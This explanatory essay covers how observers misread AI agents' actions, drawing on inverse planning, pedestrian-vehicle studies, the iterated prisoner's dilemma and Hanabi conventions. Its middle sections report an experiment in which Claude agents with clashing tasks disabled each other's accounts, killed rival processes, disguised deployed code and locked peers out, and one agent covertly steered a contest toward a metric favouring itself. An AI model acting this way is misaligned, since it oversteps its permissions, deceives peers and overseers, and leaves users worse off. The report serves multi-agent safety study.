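# When an AI agent's actions carry signals it did not intend to send

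## What is an unintended signal, and how do observers come to read one?

An unintended signal is an action that changes what someone believes about the agent who took it, even though changing that belief was no part of the agent's reason for acting. For example, when a car slows for a red traffic light, a pedestrian at the kerb a little before the light may think the driver is giving way, though the driver may not have noticed anyone there. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, a study of how pedestrians cross in ambiguous situations, recreates this situation in a simulated street. The light is 34 metres to the pedestrian's left and two vehicles are already waiting at it, so cars coming from the right have a reason to brake that is unrelated to the pedestrian.

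Someone who steps out because the car braked is being reasonable, since cars that brake near pedestrians often stop for them. AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to carry out a task, can mislead observers in the same way. An agent may stop another program, lower an offer or move an army in a game because doing so serves its task, and an observer may take the action for a declaration, a threat or a promise.

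### Agents, observers and signals

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) describes the multi-agent version, called a Markov game. At every step all the agents act, their joint action moves the environment to a new state, and a reward function scores that action. This set-up does not include what the agents believe about one another. Other agents' beliefs matter to an agent only when they change what those agents do and so change its later rewards.

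An observer is any party, human or machine, that sees an agent's actions and draws conclusions from them. A signal is an action that changes what an observer believes about the agent's goals, knowledge or future conduct. If θ is what the observer wants to know, then action a is a signal to that observer whenever P(θ | a) differs from P(θ). Whether an action is a signal depends on the observer as much as on the agent. The pedestrian learns something when the car brakes at the red light, but a passenger who saw the light change does not. Inaction is also a signal if the observer expected the agent to act.

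### Older distinctions

This is a wide sense of "signal", and biologists use a narrower one. *Animal Signals* (2003), by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, defines a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. Any other feature of the world that an animal can use as a guide is a cue. For example, mosquitoes find mammals by following exhaled carbon dioxide upwind, but mammals did not evolve to exhale it in order to attract mosquitoes. By this standard, every unintended signal is a cue. The wider sense is more practical here because an observer often cannot tell a signal from a cue, and it updates its beliefs in either case. Cues can also become signals once the sender benefits from the response, and reinforcement learning can produce a similar change when an action acquires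 a conventional meaning during training.

In his 1957 article "Meaning", the philosopher Paul Grice drew a related distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Spots naturally mean measles, and they cannot mean measles in a patient who does not have it. Three rings on a bus bell mean non-naturally that the bus is full, and the conductor may be wrong or lying. In non-natural meaning, somebody intends to produce a belief in an audience, and intends the audience to form it by recognising that intention. In many misreadings of unintended signals, the observer mistakes natural meaning for non-natural meaning. The car's braking naturally meant that the car was losing speed, but the pedestrian took it as "after you". Grice also described a case in between, in which Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead, but she does not need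 to recognise his intention, since the head is evidence enough. An agent can therefore intend to produce a belief without telling anybody anything.

Observers can put a lot of weight on an act that was never addressed to them. Robert Jervis offered an explanation for diplomacy in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguishes "signals" from "indices". Signals are statements or actions whose meaning rests on an understanding among the parties, such as a diplomatic note, and a deceiver can issue them as easily as an honest government can. Indices are statements or actions that observers trust because they believe them to be tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions. An act that nobody staged for an audience looks like an index because it seems undoctored.

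Economists make a similar point with costs. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. A costly signal is an action that observers believe because it would be too expensive for a sender of another kind; Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers is the standard case. Suppose that being believed is worth b to the sender, that the action costs an able worker c₁ and a less able one c₂. The action separates the two when

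c₁ < b < c₂

since only the able worker then finds it worth taking. Actions that an agent takes for its task nearly always cost something (time, computing power, a lost opportunity), so an observer on the lookout for costly signals will find plenty of them. But the agent paid that cost for the task's sake. The benefit b never entered its reasons, and the inequality that would justify the observer's confidence need not hold.

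A final distinction is between explicit and implicit communication. Grupen and colleagues start with a definition from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues, in which communication is implicit when behaviour gives information away unintentionally. They point out that applying this definition to artificial agents means ascribing human-like mental states to them, so they use one based on what an experimenter can observe. An implicit signal is whatever an agent's physical position gives away, while explicit communication requires a separate message. *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023), a traffic study, also leaves intent out of its definition. It counts behaviour as explicit if it informs others without affecting the sender's own movement or perception, as a hand gesture does. Behaviour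 is implicit if it affects the sender's movement or perception and others can also read it as a cue. Under this definition, a driver who accelerates to claim the right of way sends an implicit signal on purpose. "Implicit" therefore describes the channel, whether or not the sender intended to communicate.

### Four things an action can seem to announce

The usual vocabulary for what an action may tell others about the future comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A statement of intent tells others what the agent is going to do anyway. In a threat, the agent declares that it will do harm unless the other side complies, though it would rather not, because carrying out the threat hurts the agent too. In a promise, the agent undertakes to do something that the other side wants and that the agent may later be tempted to skip. Schelling observed that the agent loses something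 when a threat fails or a promise succeeds, because it then has to follow through. This gives the agent a reason to back out, so neither is credible without a commitment, which is a step that binds the agent's later choice, such as a general burning the bridge behind the army.

A single ordinary action can invite all four readings. Suppose one software agent locks a file that another agent also uses. The second agent may conclude that the first is about to edit the file, or that it will keep others out until they leave its work alone. The second agent may also expect the first to release the lock once the second has finished its own part, or think that the first has committed itself to this file and will not work elsewhere. The first agent may have wanted only to avoid a write error.

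Commitments cause particular difficulty because others can rely on one that the agent never made. If the agent later finds a better course of action and takes it, it will see this as only a change of plan, but those who planned around the supposed commitment will think it broke its word.

### A test for "unintended"

Whether a signal was intended depends on why the agent acted, and people disagree about what "why" means for software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that experimenters can test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intended the growth. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money,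 and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would want the fire just as much, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would burn.

A signal is unintended if the agent would act the same way even when its action makes no difference to what the observer believes. Braking at a red light is an unintended signal to a pedestrian, because the driver would brake even if the pedestrian were already convinced that the car was stopping. Flashing the headlights to wave someone across is an intended one, because the driver would have no reason to do it if it didn't affect what the other person believed.

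A shortcut is to ask whether the agent would have acted the same way had the action not changed anyone's beliefs. This usually gives the same answer as the test of Ward and colleagues, but not always. Suppose a driver pulls out of a side road, counting on an approaching driver to see the move and brake. The first driver would have stayed put if the move had changed nobody's beliefs, so it counts as a message under the shortcut. It does not under Ward and colleagues' test, because pulling out would still be better than waiting if the other car were certain to brake anyway. The driver pulled out to get home, and needed the other driver to notice only so that the move would be safe.

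Bob's case carries over in another way. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent but not side effects that the agent foresees with near certainty. An agent may therefore know that an action will look hostile, take it anyway, and still send an unintended signal, so calling a signal unintended does not imply that the agent was innocent or even careless.

Agents also act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her, and values the tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would persuade her to give. Her donation also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Ward and colleagues look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action as good as the one she took. That set includes her friends' good opinion but not her place on the mailing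 list. An action done partly for the task and partly for show therefore counts as an intended signal if the show was needed for the agent to choose it.

All this assumes that somebody knows what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition that doesn't require this knowledge, which can be tested by fixing the outcome in the environment and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. When they asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning it picks the best policy under every such intervention,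 and if it changes its policy only when the change makes it strictly better off. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

Their own counterexample shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the new sentence may have shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to set. An experimenter who tells an agent "the others already believe you are hostile" runs the same risk, because that sentence may alter what the agent is trying to do.

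### From action back to goal

Observers rarely get to run such tests. They see an action and infer a goal from it. Cognitive scientists call the standard model of this reasoning inverse planning, after a 2009 article by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that serve it, and the observer reverses that process, assuming that the agent plans more or less rationally.

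*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the model in two lines. The first describes how the observer expects an agent with a given goal to behave:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

Q measures how well the action serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action available. The second line is Bayes' rule:

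P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The observer starts with a prior belief in each possible goal, P(goal), multiplies it by the probability of the action under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. After the next action, it repeats the calculation with the new beliefs as its prior.

What an observer concludes from a slightly odd action depends a good deal on β, which reflects how competent the observer assumes the agent is. A higher β leads to a stronger conclusion from the same action. If an action is one unit worse for a harmless agent than the best alternative, an observer with β = 1 expects a harmless agent to take it about 37% as often as the alternative, while an observer with β = 3 expects about 5%.

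Later work has loosened the assumption of near-rational action. The model allows for random lapses but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes, not for systematic ones. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) let the observer assume an agent that searches a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their method recovers goals even from attempts that fail or double back. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers the agent's beliefs together with its goal, so the observer can recognize that a person who opens an empty cupboard may simply be mistaken about where the cups are. These methods improve on the earlier model, but the observer must still decide which goals are possible and how an agent with each of them would behave.

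### The process that stopped twice

A small calculation shows how much that decision matters. An agent working on a shared computer finds that one of its processes has stopped. It restarts the process and finds it stopped again. The agent initially thought there was a 5% chance that another agent on the machine was hostile. It assumes that a hostile agent would cause such a stop with 80% probability, and that a benign one would do so with 10% probability, either by accident or while tidying up.

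Each stop is therefore eight times as likely if there is hostility. The prior odds of hostility are 5 to 95. One stop raises them to 40 to 95, a probability of 30%. A second raises them to 320 to 95, or 77%, so the agent now thinks it is probably under attack.

Suppose the other agent is benign but has instructions that clash with the first agent's, such as to run a different program in the same place. It might well cause a stop with probability 0.6. Each stop is then only 1.33 times as likely from a hostile agent as from a benign one, so two stops raise the observer's belief that the agent is hostile from 5% to about 9%. The table also covers a middle case, in which the observer thinks that one benign agent in ten has clashing instructions and the rest behave as in the first calculation.

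| Stops so far | Belief in hostility: no benign agent has clashing instructions | One benign agent in ten has them | Every benign agent has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 30% | 22% | 7% |
| 2 | 77% | 43% | 9% |
| 3 | 96% | 54% | 11% |

The prior belief in hostility, the evidence and the arithmetic are the same throughout. If the other agent does have clashing instructions, the misreading comes from the 0.1 figure, which is the observer's model of what harmless agents do. More stops make the misreading worse, because each one multiplies the odds of hostility over that harmless explanation by eight, and the explanation was wrong to begin with. Making a modest allowance for clashing instructions helps a lot. In the middle column, a benign agent with clashing instructions is slightly more likely (46%) than a hostile one after two stops.

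The calculation also assumes that the stops are independent of one another given the other agent's type, which can be wrong too. If a scheduled clean-up job kills the process every hour, one harmless cause produces many stops, and the later ones should hardly change the observer's beliefs.

### Why AI agents are hard to read

Observers base their estimate for harmless behaviour in people on long experience, but they have less experience with AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a case close to the example, in which agents with incompatible tasks quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

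An observer may misread an agent because the agent's objective is not among those the observer considers. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so anyone watching would have said that the agent wanted the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by the behavioural test it had never intended to get the coin. An observer who considered only "wants the coin" and "plays badly" would have misread every run, and Bayesian updating could not have led that observer to a goal they had not considered.

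Learning agents also take actions unrelated to any goal. A common training method has the agent pick an action at random a small fraction of the time, to find out what happens. If that fraction is 10% and there are five possible actions, the agent takes each one at least 2% of the time, however pointless or damaging it is. An observer who thinks a harmless agent would take a certain damaging action once in ten thousand steps therefore overrates that action as evidence of malice by a factor of at least 200. Developers often switch off random exploration before they deploy a system, so this problem mostly concerns agents that keep learning around observers.

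Observers also rely on background they assume the agent shares. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) makes an assumption common in goal inference, that agent and observer have the same model of the environment. A program with different sensors or permissions breaks that assumption without anyone noticing. A program may also lack the manners that observers take for granted. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders complained that the cars do not follow the unwritten etiquette of human driving. The same study notes that users could interpret suspending service in bad weather, a safety measure, as avoidance.

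### How people read a car that brakes

Automated cars are a good example of this, because they move in order to drive, but everyone nearby interprets their movements. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, report as a key finding of earlier research that road users rely primarily on movement to decide whether to yield.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. The car always gave way, but nobody told the participants this. The researchers tested two ways for the car to convey its confidence in its decision to yield. In one, the car braked steadily while a screen on its front showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other, the car conveyed its confidence through its braking. To show high confidence, it slowed from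 11 to 4 metres per second, sped up to 6 and then stopped. To show low confidence, it slowed to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped. In every condition, the car projected a green crossing onto the road once it had stopped.

In the interviews, seven participants said that the uneven motion expressed hesitation or uncertainty, as its designers had intended. Three took it for a system error, three thought the car was changing its mind, and two described it as confusion. Participants rated the screen higher for intuitiveness, trust and perceived safety, although four took the percentage for the battery level. On average, they also rated the car with the screen as more confident than the car without one, even when the screen showed 20%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the steady braking may be the reason. If they are right, the smooth stop affected participants' impressions more than the displayed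 number did, even though nobody had designed the stop as a message. The sample was small and young, and the comparison rests on average ratings, so this explanation is only plausible.

Tian and colleagues tested a simpler kind of motion by having thirty people in a pedestrian simulator in Leeds watch a car approach at 25, 40 or 55 km/h. The car braked early, braked late or held its speed, and participants had to say whether it was stopping for them or passing. They tended to see a slow car as yielding whether or not it was. In inverse-planning terms, they gave too little probability to the car being slow for some other reason. But they did not always act on this mistaken belief. When the car was enough seconds away, its speed affected their judgements and their crossings in opposite ways, which suggests that they were then deciding whether to cross by the size of the gap.

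*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a problem that Barry Brown and colleagues named "the halting problem" after studying videos of self-driving cars in traffic. A car stops, and other road users cannot tell whether it is yielding to them. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that a self-driving car at an American four-way intersection waits much longer than a person would. When it does set off, it sometimes moves at the same moment as another car and then stops again. Both the long wait and the second stop confuse human drivers. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". An engineer may see halting as the safest thing a vehicle can do when it is unsure, but the drivers around it still have to decide what the halt means, and some will take it as an invitation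 to go.

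## Why do AI agents take each other's side effects for hostility?

When two AI agents share a computer and one misreads the other's action, that mistake can lead to a long series of others, because each agent acts on what it believes about the other, and the other then has to interpret that action too. This can do more damage than a pedestrian misreading a braking car, where the mistake usually goes no further because the car keeps to its plan.

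Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, created such a situation in an experiment with incompatible tasks, published in August 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to migrate the same backend (the part of a program that runs on a server) from Python, each to a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and they had no ready-made way to talk to one another, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

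All the models soon assumed that the others were impeding their work on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own contributions, and grew more aggressive over time. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept stopping rival processes, and disguised some of the code they deployed.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent settled it by locking the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to go on. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, by standing down or otherwise. The remaining runs never settled.

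| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (older models) | Most ended by force or never settled; dozens were still unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours; some went from a lockout to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

The figure for Mythos 5 amounts to about 118 of 120 runs, but it measures only how the fighting ended. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked the others out before they resolved the conflict productively. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

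Anthropic suspects that whether agents can settle such a conflict by themselves depends on two things. The first is whether a model consistently considers what the other agents are thinking, predicts how they will react, and acts on that prediction. The second is whether it has the judgement to stop and defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, that of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider the other agents' goals. This explanation fits the outcomes, but the experiment did not measure foresight separately, and the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

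Persistence may also matter. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that as reinforcement learning becomes more aggressive, increasingly subtle mistakes by overeager agents may cause surprising conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative.

### From side effect to feud

A simplified version with two of the agents shows how the conflict can build. The Rust agent finishes its program and deploys it, which removes the TypeScript version from the server. It would have deployed the program regardless of what anyone thought of it, and may not have known the TypeScript version was there. Any message the other agent reads into the removal is an unintended signal.

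The TypeScript agent discovers that its work is gone. Like the agent whose process kept stopping, it may not consider that someone else has instructions to put a different program in the same place, so it concludes that somebody is interfering. It restores its version and starts a guard program to stop anything else from running in its place, which it regards as defence.

The Rust agent now finds that its process stops every time it starts. It concludes that another agent is working against it, and this time it is right, because the guard program exists to keep it out. When it retaliates, the TypeScript agent takes this as confirmation of its original suspicion, although its own defensive step provoked the retaliation. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other. It is also a worry in simulated crises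 between states.

An agent in this situation needs to consider how its own last action looked. Suppose the Rust agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the other agent is hostile and an 80% chance that it is an ordinary worker. It assumes there is an 80% chance that a hostile agent would run a guard program and a 5% chance that an ordinary worker would. When it sees the guard program, its estimate of the chance that the other agent is hostile rises from 20% to 80%.

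Now suppose it remembers that its deployment may have wiped out somebody's work. It estimates that half of all ordinary workers would have taken that for an attack, and that a worker who feels attacked would run a guard program with probability 0.7. The probability for an ordinary worker is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375

and the belief in hostility rises only to 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the foresight that Anthropic describes could matter so much. An agent that leaves its own conduct out of the explanation will find malice in behaviour that it provoked.

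### What one mistake costs

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a much simpler game, in which the points lost to such a feud can be calculated exactly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat, the strategy Anatol Rapoport proposed and which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

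Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake will cooperate forever. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) discusses the noisy version of the game, in which a player has a small chance of making the opposite move to the one it chose. As the title suggests, a player who suffers a defection must then work out whether the other player intended it.

Write C for cooperate and D for defect, and put the first player's move before the second's. The last round must then have been CC, CD, DC or DD. If nobody makes a mistake, each tit-for-tat player copies the other, so the two letters change places:

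CC → CC

CD → DC → CD → DC, and so on

DD → DD

A single mistake during mutual cooperation therefore leads the players to take turns punishing each other, each for the other's previous punishment. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of this field, describes this as a deadlock with no real hope of escape. Only another mistake can end it, and that mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to cooperation.

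Let e be the probability that a move goes wrong, and let it be small enough that two mistakes in one round hardly ever happen. Since either player can make the mistake, CC turns into the alternation with probability 2e per round. So does DD. The alternation turns into CC with probability e and into DD with probability e. In the long run the pair must enter CC as often as it leaves, which means that

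2e × P(CC) = e × P(alternation)

and the same holds for DD. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in CC, a quarter in DD and half in the alternation, which it divides equally between CD and DC. Each player's average score per round is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

The long-run average is 2.25 instead of 3 for any error rate e above zero, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin. A lower rate delays the first mistake and makes each phase last longer, but it doesn't change that average. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average.

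### Generosity and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives some defections at random, for example one in three. After a mistake, the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead with probability 1/3, and then both are cooperating again. The run of defections lasts three rounds on average, counting the mistake itself. In each of those rounds the players score 5 points between them instead of 6, so the pair loses an average of 3 points per mistake.

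The risk of exploitation limits how forgiving a player should be. If a generous player forgives one defection in three, an opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating breaks even on average. The opponent gains 2 points by defecting, scoring 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 2/3, and the opponent loses 3 points if that happens, for an expected loss of 2. At any higher forgiveness rate, the opponent would come out ahead.

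Players using contrite tit-for-tat keep track of who is in the wrong. Each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only for a player in good standing whose opponent is in bad standing, and contrite players defect only then. Suppose Alice defects by mistake. She is now in bad standing, so in the next round she cooperates and accepts Bob's retaliation, which does not harm his standing. Her cooperation restores her good standing, and in the round after that both cooperate, having lost 2 points between them.

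The two remedies also divide the loss differently. With generosity, the player who made the mistake breaks even on average and the other player takes the whole loss, whereas with contrition each player loses 1 point.

| Strategy | Average score against a copy of itself, with 1% of moves going wrong | Score against a player who always defects | That defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
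| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns leave out the opening round and any mistakes. A generous player loses points against a constant defector because it forgives in a third of the rounds and scores nothing in them. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds more generally that the strategies that do best under noise are maximally forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studies a version with alternating turns, concludes that forgiveness does not succeed in a population ruled by exploiters, even when cooperation is valuable.

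Contrition does no worse than tit-for-tat against a constant defector, because the defector never regains good standing. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) reports that it can invade a population of defectors as well as tit-for-tat can, and that two contrite players recover far better than two tit-for-tat players after one makes a wrong move by mistake. But contrition is vulnerable to errors of perception, according to the same paper.

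This weakness matters most for misread signals. Suppose Alice cooperates, but Bob believes that she defected. He defects in return and thinks he is justified. Alice knows of no justification, so she considers him in bad standing and retaliates. Bob has meanwhile gone back to cooperating because he thinks the matter is closed, so he takes her retaliation for a new offence. They are again retaliating in turn, and each thinks the other started it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes standing as public information, and contrition needs a record that both sides accept. An exploiter who could falsify that record could make a contrite player accept undeserved punishment.

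Generosity needs no such record, since a generous player forgives without deciding who was at fault. Boyd and Mathew (2021) note that it can cope with rare errors of perception, but that nobody has shown it to sustain cooperation when errors are frequent. The choice of remedy also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) report in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective among players who have not adapted to noise, but that contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even more effectively among players who have.

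### How much of the conflict was misreading?

Some of what ended the fighting in Anthropic's experiment looks like contrition. In many of the runs that reached a truce, agents apologised in text files or in notes attached to code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. These notes gave the agents something like the shared record that contrition requires. The agents were also seeking an arbiter when they asked for a human, which is the remedy Boyd and Mathew study for disagreements about what happened.

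In other respects the game is a poor model of the experiment. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma can both do well by cooperating, but a backend that must end up in one language cannot satisfy three users who each asked for a different one. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest, compared the performance of the three versions and kept the winner. In Anthropic's example, the Go and TypeScript agents gracefully gave way to the Rust agent and abandoned what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects that the truce succeeded but left two of the three users worse off, and neither had agreed to it.

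The Rust agent in that example expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be shopping for a metric. It used its ability to foresee how others would read its actions, which Anthropic thinks the older models lacked, both to make peace and to get its way.

Forgiveness also doesn't work as it does in the game. A generous player can forgive a mistake because it is unlikely to be repeated in the next round. If the TypeScript agent forgives the Rust agent for replacing its program, the Rust agent will replace it again because it still has instructions to do so.

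Some agents also considered using force without seeing the others as enemies. In one run, Mythos Preview thought about revoking the other agents' access. It weighed the harm this might do to "real colleagues" against endless redeployments that would make the system unusable. An agent can reason this way even when it understands that the others are only following their own instructions, so at least part of the conflict came from the agents' clashing goals.

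The way the truces began is the best evidence that misreading also contributed. Anthropic reports that agents sometimes came to see the others' behaviour as the result of conflicting instructions instead of hostility, and then stopped escalating. Their instructions still conflicted, so if the clash of goals had been the only cause of the sabotage, understanding it would have given them little reason to stop. But this evidence comes from runs that went well, and Anthropic did not choose which agents would reach that understanding. Those that did may also have been more willing to give way.

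The experiment lacks a control in which the agents get the same three conflicting instructions but each knows from the start what the others have to do. If these informed agents sabotaged each other just as much, their conflicting goals would be enough to explain the sabotage. If they negotiated or asked a human right away, misreading each other's actions would explain most of it.

A test that removed the clash of goals but kept the accidental interference would also help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an incident close to this. A faulty set-up sometimes started several agents in the same directory to solve maths problems, with shared files and usage limits. Many of them stopped one another's processes and tried to protect their own, and some wrongly blamed an automated safeguard that they thought was scanning their reasoning for keywords. Agents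 can therefore fight like this without incompatible assignments, although these agents were still competing for shared resources, and this was a single incident.

Anthropic also paired every model only with copies of itself, which may find each other unusually easy to understand. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents selling the same product matched prices without any direct communication. When one Mythos 5 agent apologises to another, the recipient would probably have written something similar. Contrite players likewise do best among other contrite players. Agents from different developers might not recognise the apology, or might take advantage of it, so the 98% truce rate may not apply to them. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the researchers supplied both the incompatible tasks and the administrator rights that let agents lock each other out, so the rate also doesn't show how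 often such conflicts happen in ordinary use.

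## How does reinforcement learning give actions meanings nobody chose?

Agents that train together by reinforcement learning often develop a private code in which ordinary moves carry messages. Nobody designs the code, and agents from another run of the same training program usually can't read it. Researchers have mainly used Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study how this happens.

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack of each colour in ascending order. Each card in a stack scores a point, so the top score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Three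 wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore also draw conclusions from a teammate's choice of move. Suppose the red stack is still empty and a teammate tells you that one of your cards is red, but not its rank. It is probably the red 1, because your teammate would have had little reason to use a hint on a card you couldn't play. Players can learn from plays and discards in the same way, because everyone sees them and can ask why the player chose them over a hint.

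Experienced players even make use of wrong conclusions. In a move they call the finesse, a player gives Carol a hint about a 2 that she will mistake for a playable card. Bob, whose turn comes before hers, foresees her mistake and concludes that the hint only makes sense if his own newest card is the missing 1, so it must be. He plays it, which makes Carol's 2 playable, and the players get two cards onto the stacks using one token.

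### How a hint acquires a meaning

Some of the information in a hint is grounded, meaning that it follows from the rules alone. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this information would mean the same if a random agent had given the hint. For example, a card must be green if a player is told that it is green. A convention adds further meaning. If two players reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "playable".

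Agents can arrive at such a convention without ever agreeing on it. At the start of training, an agent's neural network has random weights, so its choices depend slightly on what it sees, for no good reason. Suppose Alice happens to hint "green" 12% of the time when Bob's newest card is playable and 8% of the time when it isn't, and that the card is playable 30% of the time. After a "green" hint, the probability that it is playable is

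(0.3 × 0.12) / (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.08) = 39%

Bob's newest card turns out to be a good play more often after "green" than at other times, so training makes him play it more after that hint, without his needing to know why. Alice's hint now tends to earn a point when the card is playable and to lose a life when it isn't, so training widens the gap between how often she gives it in the two cases, initially 12% and 8%. This makes the hint more reliable, and Bob relies on it more. By the time her rates have reached 90% and 2%, there is a 95% chance that his newest card is playable when she says "green".

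Training has turned a cue into a signal in the biologists' sense, but it could just as well have produced a different signal. If the agents had started with different random weights, "green" might have come to mean "discard your oldest card", and the pair might have scored as many points. Bard and colleagues found that agents with similar scores used different conventions. In one training run, a colour hint meant that the teammate's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while in another, the choice of colour indicated which card the teammate should play.

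*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a toy game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents trained by self-play learned to use the light as a signal. When the Alice from one training run played with the Bob from another, the pair scored 10 in about half the cases and −10 in the others, because some runs had settled on "on means dog" and some on "on means cat".

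The same thing happens in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues paired ten of their best independently trained agents with one another. Each agent scored 20 or more with copies of itself, but the mixed teams scored little more than zero. Agents trained by self-play for the board game Diplomacy have similar trouble with human players.
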